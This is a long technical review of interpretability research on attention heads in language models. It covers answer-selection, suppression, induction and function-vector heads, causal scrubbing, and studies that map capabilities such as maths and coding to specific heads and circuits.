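Ordinary text contains only the combinations in the first and last rows, where the predictions agree, so more of it would not decide the question.

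The head's weights provide evidence about the other two rows. In the residual stream, the features that mark content as relevant are almost perpendicular, so the model represents them as quite different. After passing through the head's key weights, they lie close together. The features nearest to "correct answer" were other ways of marking content as relevant, rather than features specific to multiple choice. The query side gave the same result. This favours a single behaviour, because a head that treats all these keys as similar and all these queries as similar should also respond to the combinations that never occur.

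As a stronger test, researchers could create such a combination by adding the sentiment feature to one option in a multiple-choice question, then check whether the head attends to that option. If it did, this would be much more direct evidence of a single behaviour than the similarity of the weights.

Whether combinations that never occur matter to a description of the head depends on what the description is for. Either account is enough to predict the head's behaviour on familiar text. The accounts differ on new kinds of text, because a single behaviour would extend to any new feature that the head's weights place near the others, while a set of separate behaviours might not.

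Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head is monosemantic, but they aren't fully convinced. They analysed only a few examples and did not survey the head systematically. More seriously, they admit that they have no description of the head precise enough to test, so they can't check it against every example in the data, or have another model do so, to look for cases that don't fit. They can only observe that the examples so far fit a loose template.

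The description "content the model has marked as relevant" can't be wrong if the only sign that content is relevant is that the head attends to it. To test the description, researchers have to identify the mark without looking at what the head attends to. They could use the features for this, since each is active on a recognisable kind of text, but nobody has yet listed which features count as marks of relevance.

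Some heads with broad functions can be described more precisely. Kamath and colleagues found "concordance heads" in the same model, which respond when a stated answer fits the question. They attend from "yellow" to "banana" when a prompt asks whether bananas are yellow, but attend less if the colour is red. They also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Colours and sums involve different features, but the description "attends when two things match" covers both and can be used to predict how the heads treat other pairs. The QK weights also support this description without reference to features, because the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ are mostly positive, which roughly means that similar things attract attention. This conclusion is preliminary and rests on a few kinds of prompt.

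It may be impossible to describe the answer-selection head as briefly. Luger and colleagues suspect that some single behaviours are irreducibly high-rank, meaning they depend on many independent directions in the query and key at once. A neuron is easier to describe because it depends on one direction. If they are right, the lack of a short description doesn't show that the head has several functions, but it leaves no good way to test whether the head has only one.

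### Other evidence about answer selection

The post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* gives a reason to be careful about features with convenient names. Attention heads only bring in information from earlier tokens, so if the options come before the question, the model can't mark the right one with a "correct answer" feature as it processes them.

The experiment in the post compared prompts in both orders for three combinations of Llama 3 model and question type with at least 90% accuracy in both orders. The lists of heads responsible for 80% of the direct effect on the right answer were nearly identical for the two orders, with the same heads at the top. This suggests that the heads use some other method to find the answer, at least when the options come first.

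This result doesn't refute the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is a different model. The same heads could also use a "correct answer" feature when available and other information when it isn't, as the post acknowledges. But the result does show a limit of attribution, because a feature may explain most of a head's attention on the prompts studied even if the head works almost as well on prompts where that feature can't exist.

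Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes another influence on answer-selection heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a prompt suggests that the user intends harm, features related to harm and refusal can lower these heads' attention to the right answer, and the model then often gives a wrong one. The researchers call a head an answer-selection head if selecting answers is at least one of its mechanisms, so their definition allows for others. This influence could count as a second function, but a single function that takes more than one kind of input would also explain it, because the heads still carry an answer forward and only their choice of answer changes.

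### The same-set suppression head

The researchers can precisely measure the mechanism of a third head, also in a middle layer, but they only partly understand its function. The tokens it attends from and to most strongly are mainly places, with some people and teams. At first the head seemed to connect related things, such as a team with its players, but in one text it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" and not from "Nets", although he is best known for playing for the Nets.

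Luger and colleagues guessed that the head attends to whatever does not belong. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five was foreign. The head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city 98% of the time. A head that ignored the cities' countries would do so about 20% of the time.

The researchers traced this to the head's weights by comparing vectors for countries and cities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average similarity of +0.17. After the head turns countries into queries and cities into keys, this falls to −0.47, while the similarity to foreign cities is close to zero. The head therefore pays less attention to the country's own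 cities, which leaves more for the foreign one.

Unlike the three behaviours of the line-width head, this pattern was hard to recognise in ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others contained only places from the same region, so there was no odd one out. The researchers think they have isolated part of what the head does with places, but they don't claim to have explained all the examples about places. A hypothesis can therefore have a 98% success rate on sentences written to fit it and still explain the head as a whole poorly.

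One puzzling example turned out to fit. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. Attribution showed that a feature for Zambia was active at "a", where an earlier head had put it after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. Attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and to 0.10 when they replaced it with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital. The median for the other 51 African countries they tried was 0.27.

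This example would have looked like noise or a second function to anyone reading only the text and the attention pattern, because the head was responding to information that another head had moved. This is a particular problem for surveys that sort a head's behaviour by the tokens it attends to, as the survey of head 1.4 did. Some of the behaviour they leave unclassified may belong to a function already identified.

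## Induction heads and the dispute over what they do

Induction heads are probably the best-known components of language models. Researchers have used the name since 2021, but they define it in two ways. They have also credited these heads with functions ranging from repeating a phrase to learning a new task from examples.

### The two-head mechanism

An induction head makes the model more likely to continue with token B after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. For example, a tokenizer may split "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". Once the name has appeared, the head raises the score of "ley" the next time "urs" occurs.

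Elhage and colleagues worked out how two heads in different layers do this in a two-layer attention-only model:

1. At B, a "previous-token head" in the first layer attends to A and writes information about A into the residual stream. B's position now holds a record of what came before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head in the second layer forms a query from the current token. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the query for A matches the key at B.
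3. The induction head attends to B, and its OV circuit raises B's score.

The induction head needs the earlier head because an attention score depends only on the residual stream at the two positions being compared. Without the earlier head, the stream at B's position would contain no information about A. One-layer models therefore have no induction heads.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, but it can mislead the model. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that a model became worse at predicting this "Potter" during the stage of training when its induction heads formed.

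### Two definitions

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour because they wanted to study models with up to 13 billion parameters, where tracing the mechanism through the weights was too complicated. They gave the model a random sequence of tokens twice and looked for heads that, during the second copy, attended to the token that followed the current one in the first copy ("prefix matching") and raised that token's score ("copying").

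Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write the prefix-matching score as

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

where $s$ is the length of the sequence and $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention from the $i$th token of the second copy to the token after its first occurrence. With a sequence of four tokens, a head that gives these positions 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention scores 0.8. Random tokens are useful because the model can't guess the next one from grammar or meaning.

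A head can pass this test without using the two-head mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2, where an earlier head finds the previous A and passes on its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Barez and colleagues describe the mechanism in larger models as more complex. The two definitions are easy to confuse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, explains the two-head mechanism and then reports findings about in-context learning that depend on the behavioural definition.

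The test also can't show what else a head does. Random tokens remove almost every pattern except repetition, so a head that does something more complicated on ordinary text may just perform induction on them. In GPT-2 Small, two of the three name mover heads from the task with Mary and John are in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying. But in that task they pick out the name that occurs only once, which the rule for A B … A doesn't explain.

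Many studies identify induction heads by their attention alone, without measuring whether they copy. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), for example, counts every head with a prefix-matching score above 0.3 as an induction head, and none below 0.1. But attending to the right token is different from copying it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* was worse at finding the training examples that promote induction when it used attention alone. In a model that Şahin and colleagues trained to copy less, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the score of the token they should have copied.

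A high score does not show that the model depends on the head. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with scores of at least 0.87 in all eight small models it examined. Ablating the top-scoring head significantly reduced three models' ability to complete copied text, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. Other heads in those models may have been doing the same job.

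### Testing the mechanism with causal scrubbing

Researchers used a method called causal scrubbing to test how well the two-head mechanism explains the induction heads of a two-layer attention-only model. They replaced all the inputs that should not matter under this mechanism with their values on a different text. If the mechanism fully explains the heads, the model should predict just as well as before.

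The model's normal loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the entire output of the two induction heads with their output on other texts. Recovered loss measures how much of this gap disappears when the heads receive only the inputs that the explanation says they need:

$$\text{recovered loss}=\frac{L_{\text{replaced}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{replaced}}-L_{\text{normal}}}$$

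A scrubbed loss of 0.166, for example, gives 0.047/0.053, or 89%.

The mechanism implies that the query depends only on the current token, the keys only on the previous-token head's output, and the copied content only on the attended token. The researchers recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the loss when they tested these claims separately, but only 35% when they tested all three together. They then added to the explanation step by step.

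| Addition to the explanation | Recovered loss |
|---|---|
| None (the two-head mechanism) | 35% |
| First-layer heads also change each token's representation in an average, predictable way | 62% |
| Queries and keys can use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Some first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token, which has the same effect as attending to the token itself | 86% |
| The previous-token head behaves differently around certain punctuation and short words | 89% |

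The researchers also recovered 91% by leaving several first-layer heads unrestricted, but they were less satisfied with that version because it made less specific claims. An explanation that restricted nothing would recover 100% without explaining anything.

Recovered loss can be negative or exceed 100%, so it is not literally a fraction of what the heads do. It also depends on the text. The researchers measured it after tokens where induction tends to be especially useful, and recovered less of the loss when they included all tokens.

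On one reading of the 35%, the two-head mechanism may be only a small part of what these heads do. Olah argues instead that the results refine the description of induction without showing that the heads do unrelated things. He points out that the original work already allowed for matching more than one token and presented the two-head version as the minimal one. A critic who had cited the results as evidence that the heads have other functions later agreed that the results don't address that question.

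Olah is right about this, because the test only examined where the heads get the information they use for these predictions. The largest improvement, from 35% to 62%, came from including average background processing, which doesn't give the heads a second function. But the 35% figure shows that the original mechanism was incomplete even in a very small model. Olah acknowledges that a bug in his code had led him and his colleagues to misunderstand the heads in their own two-layer model.

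### From exact matches to similar ones

Olsson and colleagues proposed that the same heads also work with similar tokens. If A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B, then after A\* B\* … A, the head promotes B. They gave examples from a 40-layer model, using heads that also passed the test with random tokens.

One of these heads helped translate between English, French and German. It attended to the word in an earlier sentence whose translation should come next, even when the languages had different word orders. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85 but its copying score was only 0.20, perhaps because later layers had to process its output further.

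Another head processed lines of invented text that followed four templates, each with its own label. After "January bird", it attended mainly to the label for "April fish", which followed the same template, rather than the label for "grey bird", which shared a word. Across similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on labels for lines with the matching template, compared with the about 25% expected if it had spread its attention evenly over earlier labels.

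Literal copying could be a special case of this more general operation, since every token resembles itself. As with the answer-selection head's marks of relevance, researchers can predict more from the broader description only if they can measure similarity without looking at what the head attends to. Olsson and colleagues had no such general measure, and they rated their examples as evidence only that the idea is plausible.

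*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives a more precise version. An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens before. Simple counting gives zero probability to anything new, so older language models add a small number $\alpha$ to every count:

$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{n_{ab}+\alpha}{n_a+\alpha V}$$

Here $n_{ab}$ is the number of times $b$ followed $a$, $n_a$ is the number of times anything followed $a$, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. Suppose "Dursley" has followed "Mrs" both times so far. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and $\alpha=0.1$, "Dursley" gets 70% and "Potter" gets 3%, whereas simple counting would give them 100% and 0%.

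The study found that trained models could match this formula when their input began with a special start token. Without it, they relied on partial matches, combining evidence from longer and shorter stretches of context. This account covers more than literal copying and still makes numerical predictions, including how the model's behaviour should change when the start token is missing.

### Copying whole words

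Some heads seem to copy the meaning of a word instead of its next token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) calls them "concept induction heads" and distinguishes them from "token induction heads", which copy one token at a time.

Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy whole words by using words that the tokenizer splits up, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". They gave the model a passage of random tokens ending in such a word, then repeated the passage, stopping just before "w". They recorded each head's activity at that point and patched it into a prompt where the earlier passage was different. A head that copies only the next token should raise the probability of "w". If it also raises the probability of "ax" one step later, it may be copying the whole word.

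They ranked the heads of four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters by this measure, and separately by how well each head copied the next random token. Few heads were near the top of both rankings. The token heads mostly attended to the next token, while the concept heads tended to attend to the end of the next word, such as "ane" in "windowpane".

In Llama-2-7B, ablating token heads prevented the model from copying nonsense but had little effect on translation. Ablating concept heads made it worse at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but not at exact copying. The model could still copy English words after losing either group, because it could use the other. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked the model to copy a sentence, it paraphrased, turning "in many cases" into "many times". The effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

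They also took the output of concept heads as the model translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched it into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". The heads therefore seem to carry a meaning that the model can express in different languages.

This extension divides induction into two functions, which lets it predict more than the original description, including which tasks a model will do worse on when researchers remove each group of heads. "Copies what comes next" covers both functions but doesn't predict how the effects of removing them will differ. The broader description may still suit some individual heads. Head 11.2 of Llama-2-7B ranks third for copying tokens but also attends to the ends of words, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may just copy the next "thing", whether a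 token or a concept.

### The in-context learning hypothesis

Olsson and colleagues made the most ambitious claim about induction heads. They proposed that these heads, including those that match similar tokens, might account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

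"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models and reports that induction heads formed abruptly early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, a measure of in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. One-layer models showed neither change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction, one-layer models also developed in-context learning.

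"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports ablations of the heads in small models. In those without MLP blocks, nearly all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The paper has no ablations for its largest models, and it describes the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as "medium" and correlational.

"In-context learning" also commonly means learning a task from a few examples. Given "hot: cold, big: small, up:", a model should answer "down", which it can't copy from the prompt. A model could improve at predicting later tokens mainly by repeating names and phrases, without getting better at tasks like this.

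### Function-vector heads

A different group of heads, called function-vector heads, may be more important for learning from examples. They carry function vectors, which are compact representations of a task such as "give the opposite". In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

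To find function-vector heads, they first averaged each head's activity over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was, and inserted the average. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer:

$$S_{FV}=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $a$ is the head's activity, $\bar a$ is its average and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the right answer $y$. They identified induction heads by prefix matching alone.

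In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in the other five the overlap was only 5% to 15%. But the scores were related. In most models, the top function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, accuracy on 19 tasks fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they spared any induction heads that were also among the top 2% of function-vector heads, accuracy in models with over a billion parameters fell about as much as it did when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads still substantially reduced accuracy when they spared the top induction heads.

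On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, however, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The two studies are therefore less contradictory than they seem. The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning led to a new prediction, but that prediction failed for learning tasks from examples in the larger models.

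Şahin and colleagues tested the connection by training a billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on tokens it could have predicted by induction. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training text. The model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. Only one of its heads ever scored above 80% for prefix matching, compared with 12 of 128 in the normal model.

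On 34 tasks where the answer usually can't be copied from the examples, the modified model did about as well as the normal one, averaging 19.5% accuracy against 20.6%. When the researchers excluded cases where the examples happened to contain the right answer, it did better than the normal model, with 22.1% against 15.1%. So a model can learn to use examples without the usual sudden growth of induction heads. The main results come from one training run per method, though, and accuracy was low on many tasks.

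### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many strong function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

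When an attention head's induction score on random tokens falls during training, there are two possible explanations, and the score fits both. The head may be losing induction, a simpler function, as it develops a more useful one. Or it may be polysemantic and perform both functions, with a lower induction score because its attention now serves several purposes.

Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation, partly because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also seriously harms performance. This is evidence that not every function-vector head depends on induction, but some heads could still combine both functions. The first explanation also does not account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

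In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues studied, the top concept head was also the top function-vector head. As groups, though, the two kinds of head affect translation differently. Patching the concept heads changes which word the model produces but not the language, while patching the function-vector heads changes the language but not the meaning. A head in both groups could have two functions, or a single function that researchers have not yet described.

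### Are they primarily induction heads?

Olah thinks most induction heads at least primarily perform induction, though some may do a little else. He bases this on informally looking at what they do on many random pieces of text. He considers previous-token heads an even clearer case of a single function, although the one in the causal scrubbing experiment had exceptions around punctuation and short words.

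The reply is that researchers discovered the mechanism by studying the heads where induction occurs, and that these heads also do an unknown amount of other work. Head 1.4 of the four-layer model, for example, performed induction but more often attended to the last few tokens. Induction is useful on far more kinds of text than the Mary and John task covers, so naming a head after induction is less likely to mislead than naming it after that task, but the name could still leave out much of what the head does.

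Experiments that change how models learn support Olah's view in one respect. Fewer induction heads formed when Şahin and colleagues reduced the benefit of copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that have a separate module for copying. On sequences of 128 tokens, these models had four induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied better. Together, the results suggest that training produces most induction heads because copying is useful. On the selected-effect account, that makes copying their function. The results don't show how much else each head does.

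To measure that, researchers could choose heads by their scores on random tokens and then examine them on ordinary text, as Luger and colleagues did with other heads in *HeadVis*. They could also keep only the induction in each head's output and see how much of the head's effect remains, as McDougall and colleagues did for copy suppression. If most of the effect remained for most of the heads, that would support Olah's claim much more strongly than informal inspection can.

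## Mapping components to tasks and capabilities

Researchers who study induction heads start with a component and work out what it does. They can also start with a capability, such as solving maths problems, and look for the components it depends on. They remove components until the model gets much worse at it, then check whether the model can still do other things. The results show how closely capabilities map one-to-one to small sets of components.

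### Importance and specificity

A component is important for a task if removing it makes the model much worse at that task. It is specific to the task if removing it harms performance on other tasks much less. A computer's power supply is important for running a spreadsheet program but not specific to it, because removing the power supply stops every other program too.

The invented figures below show how many points of accuracy a model loses when researchers remove one of two components.

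| Component removed | Loss in maths | Loss in coding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 35 |

The first row alone could mean that A is specific to maths, or that maths is easier to disrupt because one slip in a long calculation spoils the answer. If maths were easier to disrupt, removing almost any important component would harm maths performance more than coding performance. The second row rules this out, because removing B harms coding performance more.

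Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to interpret the effects of brain damage. It shows that the model needs the two components for different tasks. But A might matter just as much for a third task that nobody tested.

### Five heads for mathematics

The best evidence for a nearly one-to-one mapping comes from Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They looked for the attention heads behind maths, coding, swearing and rhyming in three Llama and three Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

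Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. Choosing five by removing each head in turn, keeping the most damaging one and starting again would take 5,120 evaluations of the model. Bair and colleagues instead removed small random groups of heads and worked out each head's contribution from the results, using the equation

$$y=\beta_0+\Phi x+\varepsilon$$

Here $y$ lists the model's accuracy in each run, $\beta_0$ is its normal accuracy, $\Phi$ records which heads each run lacked, $x$ is the effect of removing each head, and $\varepsilon$ is the part the equation doesn't explain. If accuracy is about 50% in every run that lacks a certain head and about 80% in the others, that head's entry in $x$ will be about −30. The fitting method favours solutions in which only a few heads matter, so it needs few runs. In one comparison, removing five heads found with 100 runs lowered accuracy on maths problems by 48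 points, compared with 55 points for heads found by the full search.

The equation assumes that the effects of removing heads add up, so it has no term for the extra damage when two redundant heads are both removed. The method is therefore better at finding irreplaceable heads than redundant ones.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, before and after removing five heads. The last column is the average loss on four other benchmarks, which test general knowledge, reading and common sense.

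| Model | GSM8K: normal | GSM8K: five heads removed | Share of accuracy lost | Loss on other benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9% | 10.1% | 69% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7% | 24.8% | 62% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5% | 37.8% | 52% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5% | 31.9% | 50% | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6% | 22.1% | 73% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8% | 22.5% | 51% | 0.2 |

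The share of accuracy lost falls with size in the Llama models and peaks at the middle size in the Qwen models. These figures give little support to Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger models localise capabilities more strongly.

The controls support the main result. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score by 6 points on average, compared with about 41 for the chosen heads. Replacing the chosen heads' output with an average instead of zero still lowered the score by 36 points. Removing the same heads also lowered the score on a separate set of plain sums by 60 points. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, removing the heads found with GSM8K had almost no effect on plain sums, so in that model they may have more to do with word problems than with arithmetic.

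Coding performance fell by as little as 7 points in the smallest Llama model and as much as 49 in Qwen 2.5 3B. Rhyming performance fell by 17 to 33 points, and the number of swear words fell by 22% to 80%. The swearing results are the least reliable because they come from only 12 prompts and varied widely between runs.

These five heads are necessary for maths but far from sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept them and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly, so its maths can't be attributed to these five heads alone.

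The evidence for specificity is also incomplete, because the detailed results don't include the effect of removing the maths heads on coding, or the coding heads on maths. They therefore don't establish a double dissociation. The random-head control partly compensates for this, since it suggests that removing five heads is not enough in itself to ruin maths performance.

### Universal heads and a real double dissociation

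Bair and colleagues' search kept finding a few heads for different tasks, which they call "universal heads" and left out. Removing one of them, head 1.29 in Llama 3.1 8B, reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 78.5% to about 1%, and accuracy on two coding benchmarks to zero. On one coding benchmark, the model kept writing a function that checks whether a number is prime, whatever the question. The model rhymed just as well without the head, so even this head was not needed for everything.

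It makes sense to leave such heads out of a search for specific ones, but they are evidence against the idea that the whole model is organised by capability.

The results for single heads in Llama 3.2 3B do contain a double dissociation. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, after removing each head. MMLU and ARC Challenge test knowledge with multiple-choice questions, MBPP and HumanEval test coding, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most likely continuation of a passage.

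| Head removed | MMLU | ARC Challenge | MBPP | HumanEval | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | −36.7 | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| 0.23 | −0.3 | −1.7 | −34.8 | −3.7 | −37.6 |

Results on other benchmarks count against calling head 0.14 a knowledge head or head 0.23 a coding head, as their effects on MMLU and MBPP alone might suggest. Head 0.14 has no effect on ARC Challenge, and Bair and colleagues suspect that heads like it handle the format of certain questions, not a particular kind of knowledge. Head 0.23 barely affects the second coding benchmark but does great damage on HellaSwag, which involves no code.

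A double dissociation between two benchmarks doesn't establish one between two capabilities. To show that two capabilities dissociate, researchers need several benchmarks for each, in different formats, and the heads should affect all the benchmarks for one capability and none for the other.

### Circuits that overlap across tasks

Earlier research had found that related tasks share components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes two examples from 2024. Merullo and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium, the circuit for the task with Mary and John shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Lan and colleagues found that related sequence-continuation tasks rely on a shared sub-circuit. Both groups took the overlap as a sign that the tasks use the same algorithm.

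Li and Subramani point out that the shared components might instead be ones that every task needs. To check this, they compared tasks that have little in common, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, the task with Mary and John, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of science questions.

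For each prompt, every attention head and MLP block was ranked by an estimate of how much patching it would change the answer. A task's circuit consists of the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts.

Consistency is the share of the components on a single prompt's list that belong to the task's circuit. If consistency is low, the circuit leaves out most of the components that matter for any particular prompt.

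The specificity gap compares the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the circuits of the other five tasks:

$$\text{gap}_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Here $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy lost on task $A$ when the researchers remove the circuit for task $B$. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 80 points, and removing the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 50 on average, the gap is 30 points.

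Li and Subramani estimated the effect of patching with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. They also repeated the experiment with the individual neurons in the MLP blocks. The table gives the median consistency and the average gap.

| Units | Consistency: EAP-IG | Consistency: RelP | Gap in points: EAP-IG | Gap in points: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 | 5.4 |
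| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 | 26.8 |

When circuits were made of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit harmed performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few of the same neurons mattered from one prompt to the next. A list of "addition neurons" would therefore omit most of the neurons that matter for a given sum.

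### How far the overlap counts against specialisation

The circuits behind the 0.7-point gap are very large, so the gap is weaker evidence against specialised components than it looks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 MLP blocks and about 29 attention heads. In Gemma 2 2B, it contains about 24 of the 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads.

A model without most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at almost anything. If accuracy falls close to zero whichever circuit the researchers remove, the gap will be close to zero too, even if some of the circuits also contain specialised heads. Comparing the damage with that from removing random components doesn't fully solve this, because Li and Subramani draw the random components from outside the circuit, where few or no MLP blocks remain.

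The RelP circuits overlap less, but removing one also does less damage. The average loss, as a share of the model's normal accuracy, was only 11 percentage points greater than from removing random components, compared with 56 points for EAP-IG. If removing a circuit does little more damage than removing random components, it is unlikely to damage the circuit's own task much more than other tasks.

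The two methods also find different components for the same task. Of all the components in either method's circuit for a task, only 23% are in both. By the same measure, the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlap by 56%. Which components make up "the circuit for addition" may therefore depend more on the method researchers use than on the task.

A more informative test removes only the components that are in one task's circuit but not in another's. For most tasks, removing these components harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit they belong to. For addition, however, removing them reduced accuracy by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

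This result partly agrees with Bair and colleagues, who also found components that matter much more for arithmetic than for other tasks. But the components probably differ in kind. Bair and colleagues removed only attention heads, whereas the components exclusive to addition in Llama-3.2-3B probably include several MLP blocks, because some of these blocks are missing from the other tasks' circuits.

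### Important heads and less important ones

*K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) suggests that whether tasks share an attention head depends on how important the head is. The paper studies three tasks in Gemma-9B: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, checking sums, and checking the answers to word problems. It measures how well a simple classifier can separate correct examples from incorrect ones using the model's final internal state, rather than measuring the model's answers.

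For sums, the classifier's accuracy fell from 99% to 55% when the researchers removed the most important quarter of the layers. They then looked for the smallest set of heads in those layers such that restoring any ten of them would recover at least a quarter of the lost accuracy, bringing it to at least 66%. Because the search is partly random, they ran it 20 times and ranked the heads by how often it picked them.

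The heads for grammar and sums overlapped by about 20% when heads that the search picked less often were included, and by about 9% at a stricter threshold. The heads that the search picked most reliably, called "super-heads" in the paper, were largely separate for each task. The paper's introduction mentions shared super-heads, but its results show the opposite. Word problems had no dominant super-heads.

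These results fit a model in which each task uses a few specialised heads and many shared ones. But overlap also falls as the lists of heads get shorter. Two random selections of a fifth of the heads would overlap by about 11%, and two of a twentieth by about 3%. Some of the separation between super-heads may therefore be due only to their small number. Chowdhary and colleagues also found that the heads varied between runs, possibly because several different sets can do the same job.

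### Heads that help with several relations

Removing an attention head shows what the model loses without it. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) instead looked for heads that could help the model more than they normally do.

One study examined translation from English into German, French, Polish and Russian, in cases where the right word depends on the context. The English "it", for example, can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the noun it refers to. The researchers forced an attention head to put 99% of its attention on a chosen relation, such as the one between a pronoun and its noun, and measured whether the model picked the right translation more often. With a faster way to estimate each head's effect, they were able to cover 50 combinations of model, language and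 type of ambiguity.

Some heads helped with several relations. EuroLLM 1.7B normally chose the right German pronoun 83.1% of the time. Forcing head 18-6 to attend to the noun in the German text raised this by 3.0 points, and forcing it to attend to the position where the model was about to write that noun raised it by 2.6. These two relations are almost the same, but this head and a few others also helped across languages and types of ambiguity. Maka and colleagues call them "general-purpose" heads.

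Researchers might mean three different things by an attention head's function. The head may attend to a relation, the model may need that attention, or the model may improve when the attention is stronger. A head can meet one of these conditions without the others. Head 14-9 attends strongly from the German pronoun to the English one, but the model chose pronouns about as well when researchers forced the head's attention elsewhere, possibly because other heads were doing the same job.

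The results on general-purpose heads concern the third condition. They show that these heads could contribute to several kinds of translation problem, but not that the model relies on them for all of these problems in normal use. In Barack's terms, the results are evidence of competence more than of performance.

### Whether the results conflict

Bair and colleagues suggest that localised capabilities are a general principle of how transformers are organised. Li and Subramani conclude that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are not specific to their tasks. These conclusions conflict when read as claims about whole models, but most of the results behind them are compatible.

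Bair and colleagues removed five attention heads and left every MLP block in place. Li and Subramani removed dozens of components, often including most of the MLP blocks. We would expect both results if the tasks share their MLP blocks and a few attention heads are specialised. Bair and colleagues also excluded the universal heads from removal, while Li and Subramani selected any component with a large enough estimated effect.

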